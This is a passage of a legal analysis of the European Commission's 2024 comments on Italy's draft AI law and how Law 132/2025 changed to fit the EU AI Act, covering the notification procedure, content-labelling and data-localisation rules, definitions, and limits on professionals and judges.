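# The European Commission's comments on Italy's draft AI law and its alignment with the AI Act

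## The Italian bill, the AI Act and the notification procedure

In early November 2024 the European Commission sent Italy an opinion, C(2024) 7814, on an artificial intelligence bill that the Italian government had introduced in parliament that spring. The European Union had just adopted its own AI law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act. The Commission asked Italy to use the AI Act's definitions and to drop provisions that repeated it or went beyond it. The Italian parliament amended the bill and passed it in September 2025 as Law 132/2025, which has been in force since 10 October 2025. The exchange is an early test of how much member states may still legislate on AI under the AI Act.

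Italy sent the Commission the draft under Directive (EU) 2015/1535, which requires member states to submit certain draft national rules on products and online services before adopting them. Practitioners call this the TRIS procedure, after the database in which the Commission publishes the drafts.

### A bill one day ahead of the AI Act

The Italian cabinet approved the bill on 23 April 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Drafted Bill on Provisions and delegation to the Government on artificial intelligence*. The government presented it to the Senate on 20 May as no. 1146. The EU gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. Italy had therefore drafted the bill's definitions and duties before the EU's final vote on the Act.

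The bill had 26 articles. It opened with principles and definitions, then set rules for healthcare, work, the professions, public administration and the courts. Later articles named two government agencies as the national AI authorities, gave the government power to legislate further by decree, required labels on AI-generated content, and amended copyright and criminal law.

The government maintained that none of this duplicated EU law. The Senate's constitutional affairs committee repeated the claim on 2 July 2024, in an opinion printed in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The committee cited the technical-legal analysis attached to the bill, in which the government explains how a proposal fits with existing law, and wrote that the bill does not overlap with the AI Act but accompanies it in the areas left to domestic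 law. But it also advised bringing the bill's definition of "AI models" into line with the AI Act's. The committee had therefore identified one of the mismatches a month before Italy notified the bill and four months before the Commission objected to it.

### What the dispute takes from the AI Act

EU legislation comes mainly in two forms. A directive sets a result and leaves each state to reach it through national law. A regulation, such as the AI Act, binds people and authorities without needing a national law to implement it, which lawyers call direct applicability. That is why a national article that merely repeats the AI Act is a legal problem.

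According to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *Intelligenza artificiale* (2024), the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its duties increase with the risk. It bans a few practices outright, and its main obligations apply to high-risk AI systems, which include certain uses in courts and in employment. Some other systems, such as chatbots and synthetic image generators, are subject only to transparency duties. The EU legislator deliberately placed almost no duties on most of the rest. A national limit on a low-risk system therefore conflicts with that choice, even where no article of the Act covers the use in question.

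Duties also depend on whether someone is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work. The company that sells a diagnostic tool is a provider, and the hospital that uses it on patients is a deployer. Much of the Italian bill concerned people on the deploying side, such as doctors, lawyers, employers and judges.

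The European Parliament and Council have since amended the AI Act through the *Omnibus digitale sull'IA* (2026) of 8 July 2026. In its opinion, the Commission assessed the Italian bill against the original text.

### The TRIS procedure, step by step

A state must notify drafts of "technical regulations". The term covers technical specifications and other requirements for products, bans on making or selling a product or on providing a service, and "rules on services". A service here means one normally provided for payment, at a distance, electronically and at the user's individual request. A rule on services counts only if it is aimed specifically at such services, not if it affects them incidentally. The Directive covers video on demand but not radio or television broadcasting. By these tests, a duty to label online video is a clear candidate for notification, but a lawyer's duty to tell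 clients about the use of AI is much harder to bring within the definition.

A state has to notify a draft while it can still make substantial changes. Under Article 5(1) of the Directive, as Burelli (2025) summarises it in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, the state sends the draft immediately and explains why it is necessary, unless the draft already makes this clear. The Court of Justice held in *Commission v Italy* (1997), a case about an Italian asbestos law, that a state should send the whole bill even if only two or three of its provisions are technical. The Court added that the state may bring the non-technical provisions into force without waiting.

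Article 6(1) requires the member state to wait three months from the day the Commission receives the draft before adopting its technical provisions. During this standstill period, the Commission and the other member states can respond through two main instruments.

- Comments, under Article 5(2), are the weaker one. The state must take them into account as far as possible, and they do not lengthen the standstill.
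- A detailed opinion, under Article 6(2), is a formal finding that the draft may obstruct the free movement of goods or services, or the freedom of service operators to establish themselves. It extends the standstill to four months for rules on services and to six months for most other technical regulations.

The four- and six-month periods both run from receipt of the draft, so a detailed opinion issued on the last permitted day extends the standstill by one or three months. The Directive also has standstills of twelve and eighteen months to protect EU legislation that has not yet been adopted. These did not apply to the Italian bill, which was notified after the AI Act had become law.

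A state that receives a detailed opinion must tell the Commission what it proposes to do in response. For rules on services, it must also explain, where appropriate, why it cannot follow the opinion. The Commission then comments on the response, but it cannot veto the text. Once the standstill ends, the state may adopt its text unchanged. The Commission's remedy is the infringement procedure under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which can lead to a case before the Court of Justice.

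If the state changes the draft, it must notify it again and wait again when the changes significantly alter its scope, bring forward its timetable, add requirements or make existing ones stricter. Loosening a rule does not require a new notification. Italy relied on this exception for another draft, 2023/0554/IT, on investment in Italian audiovisual works. In a message in the European Commission's database, it explained that a new notification "did not seem necessary" because the changes reduced the burden on investors and largely followed the detailed opinion.

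The last step is to send the Commission the adopted text. The European Commission's log for another Italian draft is an example of a complete file. The Commission received the draft on 16 October 2024 and issued a detailed opinion on 15 January 2025, one day before its three months ended. Italy replied on 24 February, and the Commission received the adopted text on 21 October.

If a state skips a step in the notification procedure, national courts may have to disregard the resulting rule. In *CIA Security* (1996), a dispute between Belgian firms over an alarm system that lacked national approval, the Court of Justice held that individuals can rely on the notification duty before national courts, which must refuse to apply a technical regulation that the state did not notify. *Unilever Italia* (2000) extended this to rules that a state notifies but adopts before the standstill period ends,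 as Italy had done with rules on olive oil labels. A buyer had refused to pay for 648 litres of oil because the labels did not comply, and the Court told the Italian judge to disregard the rules, even though the dispute was between two private companies. A defendant in an ordinary contract case can therefore raise the legislator's procedural error, even years later.

More recently, Italy again adopted a draft before the standstill ended. The European Commission's *Chiusura anticipata della procedura di notifica* (2024) records that the Commission closed its file on the draft, 2023/675/IT on food products, for this reason on 29 January 2024.

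### The calendar for notification 2024/0438/IT

Italy notified the AI bill on 2 August 2024, the day after the AI Act entered into force. The date comes from Agrati (2025), in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*. Two files from the same days show how the Commission counts. It received another Italian draft on 1 August and put the end of the three months at 4 November, according to the European Commission's *Projecto de regra técnica* (2024). For a Luxembourg draft that arrived on 5 August, the European Commission's *Draft technical regulation* (2024) gives 6 November. The pattern fits three months plus one day, moved to the next working day where necessary. Applied to 2 August 2024, it gives these dates:

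| Standstill | Applies if | Ends | Days from then to the Senate vote of 20 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | there is no detailed opinion | 4 November 2024 | 136 |
| Four months | a detailed opinion concerns rules on services | 3 December 2024 | 107 |
| Six months | a detailed opinion concerns other technical regulations | 3 February 2025 | 45 |

Italy could lawfully adopt the bill from the day after the relevant date. Burelli had to guess the notification date and put the end of the basic three-month period at roughly December, which is a month too late. The four-month period most naturally applies to the labelling rules in Art. 23 of the bill, which concerned audiovisual and video-sharing services. It applies less clearly to Art. 5(1)(d), on where suppliers to public bodies keep data, and a cautious government would have counted six months.

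The choice of period made no difference, because even the Senate vote of March 2025, which was only a first reading, came after the longest of the three periods had ended. Final adoption followed on 17 September 2025, more than seven months after the last date in the table. Law 132/2025 therefore cannot be challenged on the ground that succeeded in *Unilever*.

Burelli and Agrati date the detailed opinion 4 November 2024, but the Senate's EU policy committee recorded that the Commission sent it on 5 November. Perhaps the Commission issued it on the Monday and the Italian authorities logged it on the Tuesday. A detailed opinion lengthens the standstill only if it arrives within the first three months, which by the count above ended on 4 November. Italy waited far longer than it had to, so the one-day difference does not affect whether it complied with the standstill.

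### How much of C(2024) 7814 was a detailed opinion

A harder disagreement is over which of the Commission's objections belonged to its detailed opinion. Burelli, relying on an annex to the Chamber of Deputies record for 11 November 2024, confines the detailed opinion to Arts. 5(1)(d) and 23 of the bill. Agrati relies on the same annex and names the same two articles, but narrows Art. 23 to paragraph 1(b) and (c). The EU policy committee, in the Senato della Repubblica file, lists ten points under the single heading of a detailed opinion. Three of them concern the provisions Burelli and Agrati name. The other seven concern the bill's reference to the AI Act, its definitions, patient information, the professions, the courts, the independence of the authorities, and penalties.

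Two law firms also use the committee's term, "detailed opinion". Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation* presents all the points as one detailed opinion, and ADVANT Nctm's *Artificial intelligence bill* applies the term to C(2024) 7814. They add little support for the committee's description. The Hogan Lovells summary follows the committee's list almost point for point, down to the phrases it quotes, so it may well have no other source.

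The two versions are compatible if the document had two parts, a detailed opinion on the technical regulations and comments on everything else. The Commission can put both in one letter. The definition of "AI models" supports this reading. Burelli writes that the Commission left it out of the detailed opinion because a definition is not formally a technical rule, but according to the committee's list, the Commission objected to that definition. Both statements can be true if the objection was a comment. The committee also describes the Commission as "suggesting", "inviting" and "recalling" in most of the seven other points. This sounds like the language of comments, though a paraphrase is weak evidence of the points' legal category.

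None of these accounts reproduces the Commission's text, so the question remains open. Anyone can ask the Commission for the document. In *France v Schlyter* (2017), the Court of Justice upheld a ruling that the Commission had been wrong to withhold a detailed opinion on a French draft during the standstill period.

The difference between a detailed opinion and a comment was procedural for the Italian government, which had to report to the Commission on every point in the detailed opinion but only had to give the comments serious consideration. The difference matters less to a court or a company, because the AI Act takes precedence over a conflicting national rule whether the conflict appears in the detailed opinion, in the comments or nowhere in the letter.

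### From the opinion to the vote

On 20 November 2024, about two weeks after the Commission sent its comments, the Senate's EU policy committee found no problems with the bill's compatibility with EU law. Its opinion does not mention the comments (C(2024) 7814). However, the committee advised either aligning the bill's definitions with those in the AI Act or simply referring to the Act's, because differences could cause trouble. It also wanted the government's deadline for adapting national law to the AI Act cut from twelve months to three, to meet the Act's date of 2 August 2025.

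The justice committee gave a favourable opinion the same day, but some of its suggestions conflicted with the Commission's. The Commission wanted Italy to remove limits on the professional use of AI systems that are not high-risk. The justice committee proposed that professionals disclose their use of AI in a written notice signed by the client. Without this notice, the contract would be void.

A week later the EU policy committee examined the amendments to the bill. This time it set out the Commission's ten points and recalled the case law that forbids states to duplicate a regulation in national law. It raised no objection to any of the amendments, "on the premise" that the detailed opinion would be respected, but it provided no means of applying this condition. It did not identify which amendments met the Commission's points, and it did not change its finding of 20 November on the bill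 itself.

In March 2025, the rapporteurs of the two Senate committees responsible for the bill tabled new versions of several contested articles. The justice committee again disagreed, and on 19 March it asked for the original wording on AI in the courts, which limited judges' use of AI to organisational tasks and legal research. The Commission had asked Italy to bring that wording into line with the AI Act. The Senate did not follow the committee's request. The text it passed on 20 March dropped bill Art. 23, referred to the AI Act for its main definitions and softened the other provisions that the Commission had criticised in healthcare, the professions and the courts. The bill now had 28 articles, after three additions and one deletion.

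The bill now also included Art. 3(5). The legislation committee of the Camera dei deputati noted that this article provided that the measure creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and models. In 2024 the government had asserted this in an annex, not in the bill itself.

The Chamber approved the bill with further changes on 25 June 2025, by 136 votes to 94 with 5 abstentions, according to the Partito Democratico's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The party, which was in opposition, voted against the bill. The headline of its dossier lists missing funds, weak protection of workers and the security of sensitive data, but does not mention the dispute with Brussels. Because of the changes, the bill returned to the Senate, which gave final approval on 17 September 2025, according to Liguori's *New Italian legislation on artificial intelligence*.

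Little is known about what the government told the Commission in those ten months. Hogan Lovells says members of the government cleared the amendments and stressed the need to take the opinion into account, but the Senate file shows that the EU policy committee did this. Agrati's account, which runs to late July 2025, mentions neither a reply to the Commission nor a second notification.

A second notification was probably unnecessary, because the Senate had deleted one of the two notified provisions and made the other less binding, and the Directive requires a new notification for stricter rules, not milder ones. Italy still had to reply to the Commission's opinion, as a state must even when it intends to comply in full. If Italy never replied, it breached the Directive, but neither *CIA Security* nor *Unilever* makes a law unenforceable for that reason. Those judgments concern drafts that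 a state did not notify or adopted too soon. The remaining legal risk is an infringement procedure. According to Agrati, the Commission had warned in its opinion that it might open one if Italy disregarded its points in the final text. Agrati thought that parliament had broadly accepted those points but that the risk remained.

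## The rules on AI labels and data centre location

The detailed opinion centred on Art. 23 of the bill, on labels for AI-made content, and Art. 5(1)(d), on where suppliers to public bodies keep data. Parliament deleted the labelling rules and rewrote the data rule.

### What bill Art. 23 required

Article 23 of the bill would have amended Italy's code on audiovisual media, Legislative Decree 208/2021. Its main rule, in paragraph 1(b), covered informational content that audiovisual and radio services distribute on any platform, including on demand. If someone used AI to generate such content, or to alter any part of it, so that it presented false facts as real, it had to carry a visible sign with the acronym "IA", for *intelligenza artificiale*. Audio content needed an announcement, or another technology that let listeners recognise it. The sign had to appear at the start and end of both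 the broadcast and the item, and after every advertising break. The author was responsible for complying, or the owner of the economic rights if that was someone else.

Paragraph 1(c) would have required video-sharing platforms under Italian jurisdiction to protect the general public from the same kind of misleading AI content. It would also have required them to give uploaders a way to declare material that they knew, or could reasonably be presumed to know, was made or altered by AI.

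The government played these duties down. According to the Senato della Repubblica file, it told the Senate's budget committee in July 2024 that the article merely had Agcom, the communications regulator, "promote" codes of conduct, but acknowledged in the same answer that Agcom would also penalise breaches.

### The bill and Art. 50 of the AI Act compared

Art. 50 of the AI Act divides transparency duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. The paragraphs the Commission cited against the bill compare with it as follows.

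| Provision | Who must act | Content | Form | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Art. 23(1)(b) | Author or owner of economic rights | Informational content that presents false facts as real through AI | "IA" sign or audio announcement at fixed points | Manifestly creative, satirical, artistic or fictional works |
| Bill Art. 23(1)(c) | Video-sharing platforms under Italian jurisdiction | The same, plus any AI-made or AI-altered user video for the declaration tool | Protective measures and a declaration tool | None stated |
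| AI Act Art. 50(1) | Providers | Direct interaction with an AI system, such as a chatbot | Design that informs the person | Where the use of AI is obvious; some law enforcement uses |
| AI Act Art. 50(2) | Providers | Synthetic audio, images, video and text | Machine-readable mark that makes the output detectable | Standard editing aids; minor changes to the input; some law enforcement uses |
| AI Act Art. 50(4) | Deployers | Deepfakes; text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Clear disclosure by first exposure at the latest | Lighter disclosure for artistic or satirical works; no duty for text under human review and editorial responsibility; some law enforcement uses |

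Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* describes a deepfake as an image, audio or video that resembles existing people, places or events and falsely appears authentic.

Suppose an Italian news channel reports on a flood in a programme with one advertising break. An editor takes real footage of a street that stayed dry and uses a generative tool to make the street look flooded. The channel made the clip itself, so it is the author under the bill and the deployer under the AI Act.

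Under the bill, the channel would have had to show the "IA" sign five times: when the programme opens, when the clip starts, when the clip ends, after the break and when the programme closes. Under the AI Act, the clip is a deepfake, so the channel must make clear to viewers, no later than when they first see it, that it is manipulated, but can choose the words or symbol. The company that sells the editing tool, which would have had no duty under the bill, must separately ensure that the tool's output carries a machine-readable mark.

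If the editor only sharpened the picture with AI, neither the bill nor the AI Act requires the channel to label the clip. If the clip belongs to a satirical show, the bill required no label, but the AI Act still requires the channel to disclose the manipulation in a way that does not spoil the work. If a freelance producer made the clip and sold all rights to the channel, the bill put the duty on the channel as rights owner, whereas the AI Act puts it on the producer, who used the tool.

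### Why the Commission objected to the labels

According to the Senate file, the Commission considered that bill Art. 23(1)(b) overlapped with Art. 50(2) and (4) and went beyond them. In the case of the flood clip, two laws would have required the channel to disclose the same manipulation to the same viewers, and the Italian one would also have prescribed an acronym and a timetable. If every member state added its own such requirements, a studio selling a documentary across the EU would need a different version for each country. The German abbreviation for AI, for instance, is "KI".

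The Commission was more tentative on paragraph 1(c), finding it unclear how the platform rules avoided overlapping with Art. 50(1), (2) and (4). Burelli goes further, arguing that the national rule would be unlawful even if it added no new duty, because it would undermine the direct and uniform application of the AI Act.

The objection to the platform rules is the weaker of the two. A platform that only hosts a user's video is neither the provider nor the deployer of the system that made it, so Art. 50 does not bind it. Art. 50(1), which is about chatbots and similar systems, has little to do with uploaded video. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, was a closer match. Under its Art. 35(1)(k), the measures that very large platforms may have to take against systemic risks include marking deepfakes prominently and giving users a tool to declare them. The Senate's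 list of the Commission's points does not mention that law.

The list also omits the satire exemption, where the bill fell short of the AI Act. A broadcaster that relied on the Italian exemption would have breached Art. 50(4) once that article applied. This is a good practical argument against parallel national rules, because a company can comply with national law and still break EU law.

Italy had a counter-argument in Art. 50(6) of the AI Act, which leaves intact other transparency obligations that national law places on deployers. Neither Burelli nor Agrati considers it. This provision could have supported a narrow rule, for example on how news programmes display the disclosure. Art. 23 of the bill would have been hard to defend on this basis, because it largely regulated the same disclosure as Art. 50(4) of the Act and also bound platforms and rights owners who had never used an AI system.

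### The deletion and the wait for Art. 50

In March 2025 the Senate deleted all of Article 23 of the bill. Agrati calls this the Senate's most significant change. The deletion also removed paragraph 1(a), which would have added a reference to AI to an existing ban on manipulating information. The Commission is not reported to have criticised that paragraph.

The deputy Ilaria Cavo later tried to revive the labels in the Chamber of Deputies by proposing a new article on making AI content recognisable, according to a table of amendments compiled by AssoSoftware, an Italian software industry association. The Chamber added no such article.

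Art. 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date the AI Act originally set. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems but, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), did not change the substance of the transparency duties. Its only change to their timing, described in recital 38 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regolamento (UE) 2026/1744* (2026), is a four-month transition for the marking duty in Art. 50(2), limited to generative systems already on the market before 2 August. The transition ends on 2 December 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Fines for breaching Art. 50 run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation.

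The deletion left a gap, because neither Italian nor EU law imposed a general duty to label AI-made content for almost ten months after Law 132/2025 came into force on 10 October 2025. Bill Art. 23 would have covered part of that period. An Italian rule that expired on 2 August 2026 might have met much of the objection about overlap, because Art. 50 did not bind anyone before then.

The gap was narrower for broadcasters than for everyone else. Art. 6(2)(e) of Legislative Decree 208/2021 already prohibited techniques that manipulate news content in ways viewers cannot recognise, which covers AI without naming it. Law 132/2025 also introduced a criminal offence for deepfakes that cause unjust harm to a person. Misleading AI videos that ordinary users posted online and that harmed no particular person remained largely uncovered. FEDIL notes that content published before the start date needs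 no retroactive label, so some of these videos may never be labelled.

The EU has since developed a common visual label. In June 2026 the Commission issued a voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, under which deployers use an EU icon or an equivalent (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories may add an acronym to the icon or label and must place it where people notice it immediately. They can also add an audible disclosure. The icon is close to what Italy wanted viewers to see, but a broadcaster can use it in every member state and does not have to sign the code.

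### Data centres in Italy

Article 5(1)(d) of the bill required public authorities to steer the public administration's online purchasing platforms towards certain AI suppliers. Buyers were to prefer solutions that keep and process "critical" data in data centres in Italy, and models with high standards of transparency about training and development. Authorities had to do this in line with competition law, non-discrimination and proportionality.

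States do not usually notify public purchasing preferences as technical regulations. Italy probably did so because of Regulation (EU) 2018/1807 on the free flow of non-personal data. The regulation forbids member states to require that data stay on their territory, unless public security justifies the requirement and it is proportionate. The ban also covers public procurement and measures that merely hinder processing in another member state. Member states must send drafts of any new data localisation requirement to the Commission through the TRIS procedure.

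Suppose a French company offers an Italian region an AI system that it runs from Lyon. Its offer may be cheaper than a rival's and just as secure, yet the rival gains an advantage because its servers are in Milan. EU free movement law does not allow a state to put the French company at a disadvantage in this way without a good justification.

According to the Senate file, the Commission asked Italy to clarify what "critical" data meant and to limit the term to cases involving national security interests. Agrati says that the Commission also criticised the preference for Italian data centres, but cites Burelli, who makes the point in an analysis of the clause and doesn't attribute it to the Commission. The Senate file and Agrati's account differ less than they seem to, because there would be little reason to confine the preference to national security unless it restricted free movement and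 so needed a justification.

### From "critical" to "strategic"

The Senate changed "critical" data to "strategic" data, and "are preferred" to "may be preferred". The Chamber kept both changes, which appear in Art. 5(1)(d) of the Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025).

The Senate also added one requirement to the clause. To qualify for the preference, a supplier must now have its disaster recovery and business continuity arrangements in Italy too. A company with its main site in Milan and its backup in Marseille no longer qualifies. This gives critics some basis for saying that Italy should have notified the text again, since the Directive requires a new notification when a state adds requirements. The argument is fairly weak, because buyers are free to ignore the preference.

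A much stricter localisation rule nearly became law. Four months after the Commission's opinion, the Senate's lead committees added a paragraph to bill Art. 6 requiring AI systems for public-sector use to run on servers in Italy, except for systems used abroad in military operations. The stated aim was to protect the sovereignty and security of citizens' sensitive data, which is far broader than national security. In the Chamber, the opposition deputy Anna Ascani proposed replacing "must" with "may" and requiring a security reason, according to AssoSoftware. The final law does not contain the paragraph, which the Commission had never examined.

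Parliament had several other ways to soften the data centre preference:

- Senate amendments 5.15 to 5.17 would have put data centres in other EU states on the same footing as Italian ones. Burelli thought this would solve the problem.
- The Senate's EU policy committee suggested rewarding data centres in Italy or, failing that, in NATO countries, citing a 2024 Italian cybersecurity law as precedent.
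- In the Chamber, Giulia Pastorella proposed EU territory as the general rule. Italian territory would have applied only to sensitive data that had not been anonymised, or to data classified as critical for national security.
- Luca Squeri proposed adding "as far as possible" to the preference, but withdrew the amendment on 28 May 2025.

The NATO option would have created a new problem by allowing an Italian buyer to prefer a data centre in Texas to one in Dublin, because Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta are in the EU but not in NATO. Pastorella's amendment came closest to the Commission's request, because it tied most of the remaining preference for Italy to a security reason. None of these changes reached the final text.

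Agrati argues that the clause therefore still contains a preference by nationality. Changing the verb makes the preference optional, but the clause still permits, and perhaps encourages, public bodies to treat suppliers unequally, and Agrati sees no justification for this. On this view, the company in Lyon can still lose a contract because of where its servers are, even with the wording "may be preferred".

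The best defence of the clause depends on the meaning of "strategic". Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency classifies public data as ordinary, critical or strategic. Critical data matter for functions such as health, safety and the economy, while strategic data are those whose compromise could affect national security. If Art. 5(1)(d) of the law uses "strategic" in this sense, parliament narrowed the clause roughly as the Commission had asked. EU law also leaves national security to the member states, and a government could plausibly want physical control over such data in a crisis.

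This defence has two weaknesses. Law 132/2025 neither defines "strategic" data nor refers to the agency's classification, so a buyer could interpret the word more broadly than the agency does. Also, a security aim alone does not prove that a data centre elsewhere in the EU would be less safe. The clause is probably defensible for data the agency classifies as strategic, but hard to defend for other data. A public buyer that relies on it should record the classification and explain why the location matters for that contract.

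## Definitions, restrictions on use, authorities and penalties

The Commission made seven further points on the bill, most likely as comments outside the detailed opinion. The Italian Parliament followed two of them, partly followed three and did not follow the other two. The comparison below uses Parliament's final text and the requests as the EU policy committee lists them in the Senato della Repubblica file.

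| Subject | Bill | Commission's request | Law 132/2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to EU law | Art. 1(2): interpret the law in line with EU law | Mention the AI Act | Art. 1(2): interpret the law in line with the AI Act | Followed |
| Definitions | Art. 2: own definitions of AI system, data and AI models | Refer to the AI Act's definitions without copying them | Art. 2: cross-references for systems and models, own definition of data | Partly followed |
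| Patients | Art. 7(3): right to know about the use of AI, its advantages and its decision-making logic | Limit the right to the use of AI | Art. 7(3): right to know about the use of AI | Followed |
| Professions | Art. 12(1): AI "permitted exclusively" for support tasks | Remove limits on systems that are not high-risk | Art. 13(1): AI "aimed solely" at support tasks | Not followed |
| Courts | Art. 14(1): AI only for organising and simplifying work and for legal research | Align with AI Act Art. 6(3) | Art. 15: no list of permitted uses, but ministry authorisation | Partly followed |
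| Authorities | Art. 18: two government agencies | Respect the independence that EU law requires in sensitive areas | Art. 20: the same agencies, plus financial regulators | Not followed |
| Penalties | Art. 22(3): decrees on AI used for unlawful purposes | Take account of AI Act Art. 99 | Art. 24: fines under Art. 99, plus separate decrees on unlawful uses | Partly followed |

### The reference to the AI Act

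Article 1(2) of the bill required courts and authorities to interpret and apply the law in line with EU law in general. The Senate replaced "EU law" with a reference to the AI Act. If an article of the Italian law has two plausible readings, a judge must now choose the one that fits the AI Act. Burelli (2026), in *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*, adds that the reference is dynamic, so later amendments to the Act and rulings of the Court of Justice automatically affect how Italian courts read the law.

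Burelli still doubts that the clause was wise. The AI Act already binds Italian courts, so an Italian clause requiring them to respect it may suggest that the Act applies in Italy only because parliament agreed. The Commission evidently did not share this worry, since it asked for the reference. The case law against duplication, which goes back to the Court of Justice's *Variola* judgment of 1973, targets national rules that hide their EU origin, and this clause names its source.

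### Two definitions of an AI model

The government copied the bill's definition of an AI system almost word for word from AI Act Art. 3(1). It wrote its own definition of "AI models", which covered models that identify recurring patterns in collections of data, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of various systems or applications.

The closest term in the AI Act is the "general-purpose AI model" of Art. 3(63). Such a model must show significant generality and perform many different tasks competently. The definition also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before they put them on the market. The bill had none of these limits.

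The bill's definition of "AI model" covered some models that are not general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, such as a language model that a university team is still testing before release. Bill Art. 3(2) required safeguards for the quality, security and transparency of such a model's data and development. The team would have had to classify the same software under both the Act and the bill, and a company working across the EU would have needed the second classification only for Italy.

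Article 2 of the Italian law now refers to AI Act Art. 3(1) for systems and Art. 3(63) for models. This removes the conflict, but Italian law now calls "AI models" what the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models. Burelli (2026) points out in *Le definizioni nella legge italiana* that the law then uses both expressions interchangeably. Under a literal reading, a model that can only detect fractures in X-rays is not an "AI model" in Italy. This matters little in practice, since the diagnostic product built around it is still an AI system.

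Two other terms, "database" and "foundation model" (*modello di base*), have no definition in either the law or the AI Act. In November 2024 the EU policy committee suggested defining both, which the bill used in its article on health research and which remain in Art. 8 of the law.

### "Data" and the fallback clause

The Commission wanted Italy only to refer to the AI Act's definitions, but Art. 2(1)(b) of Italy's law still separately defines "data" as any digital representation of acts, facts or information, and any collection of these, including sound and video recordings. The AI Act has no such general definition. It defines narrower kinds, such as training data and biometric data, and takes "personal data" from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Burelli considers the Italian definition new and apparently in conflict with both EU laws, and expects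 companies to struggle with three sets of terms.

Italy's definition of "data" has the same wording as Art. 2(1) of the Data Governance Act (2022) and of the Data Act (2023), two EU regulations on access to data, so it is less specific to Italy than Burelli suggests. The mistake is instead that Italy copied an EU definition without naming the source, which *Variola* forbids. This probably does little harm, because no duty in the law seems to depend on exactly what counts as "data", and the main articles on personal data cite the GDPR directly.

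Law Art. 2(2) adds that the AI Act's definitions apply to anything the law does not expressly provide for. Agrati fears that readers will consult the AI Act only where Italian law has no provision, and thinks parliament could have deleted the whole article. Burelli asks why the law needs two specific references if it also has a general one. Burelli's criticism is sound but concerns only drafting. Agrati's would be serious if the clause covered the AI Act's rules, but it covers only the definitions, and law Art. 1(2) refers readers to the Act anyway. "Data" is the only term for which the Italian text comes first.

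### What patients have a right to know

Article 7(3) of the bill entitled patients to know three things. The Commission objected to two of them, the diagnostic and therapeutic advantages of the technology and the logic behind its decisions, and the Senate deleted both.

Patients lose less than this suggests, because Italy's law on informed consent, Law 219/2017, already entitles them to hear the benefits and risks of any test or treatment. The bill covered advantages but not risks. The greater loss is information about the decision-making logic. AI Act Art. 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only for systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Diagnostic software is usually high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is in Annex III, so Art. 86 usually would not cover it.

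The Commission was also more lenient here than its reasoning implies. The AI Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them (Art. 26(11)) also covers only Annex III systems. It will usually not apply to a hospital that uses AI to read scans, so even the shortened Italian right goes further than the AI Act.

### Limits on professionals

Article 12(1) of the bill allowed members of the "intellectual professions", such as lawyers, accountants and architects, to use AI only for tasks that support their professional activity, and required human intellectual work to predominate.

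The Commission asked Italy to remove every restriction on systems that are not high-risk. For example, a translation tool in a law office is not high-risk, and the AI Act does not limit how much of the translation work it may do. If each country set its own limit, the same use of the tool would be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another.

The Senate changed the wording on AI use from "permitted exclusively" for support tasks to "aimed solely" at them. It is hard to think of a case that the new wording would decide differently, though Agrati finds it somewhat more permissive. For example, the bill made it unlawful for an accountant to let an AI tool write routine tax advice and spend two minutes checking each letter, because the tool did more than support the work and human effort did not predominate. Law Art. 13(1) keeps both conditions, since "solely" excludes the same uses as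 "exclusively" and the wording of the requirement that human work predominate is unchanged.

A statement of purpose arguably sounds more like a guideline than a prohibition, so a disciplinary body might hesitate to enforce it, though neither version had its own penalty. The accountant has a better defence in Art. 1(2) of the law. Because a court must read Art. 13 in line with the AI Act, it could decline to apply the article to low-risk tools. This defence relies on the law's reference to the AI Act and doesn't depend on the new verb.

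The Senate's justice committee, by contrast, proposed much stricter rules. Besides the signed notice, it wanted clients to be able to insist on purely human work and professionals to itemise AI use in their fees. It also wanted to ban AI systems that had not been "validated" under an EU regulation, apparently the AI Act, although it cited the wrong number. Since the AI Act requires no validation of low-risk systems, the ban would have covered most ordinary office software. Parliament adopted none of these proposals but kept the bill's duty to inform clients about the AI systems a professional uses. The committee's list records no objection to that duty, although the Commission had opposed extra information for patients.

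Another argument is that the EU had no authority in the matter. The AI Act governs how people make, sell and operate AI systems. What a lawyer or doctor then does with the output is arguably part of the professional service, over which the EU has no general power to legislate. If so, the Commission's requests on patients, professionals and courts lose much of their basis. The bill's wording weakens this argument, because it restricted the use of AI systems and did not mention their output.

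### Limits on judges

The Commission asked Italy to align bill Art. 14 with AI Act Art. 6(3), which is an exception to the high-risk category. Annex III includes systems that help judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. Under Art. 6(3), a system on that list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. The Act gives four situations in which this can apply:

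- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human assessment.
- It does preparatory work.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

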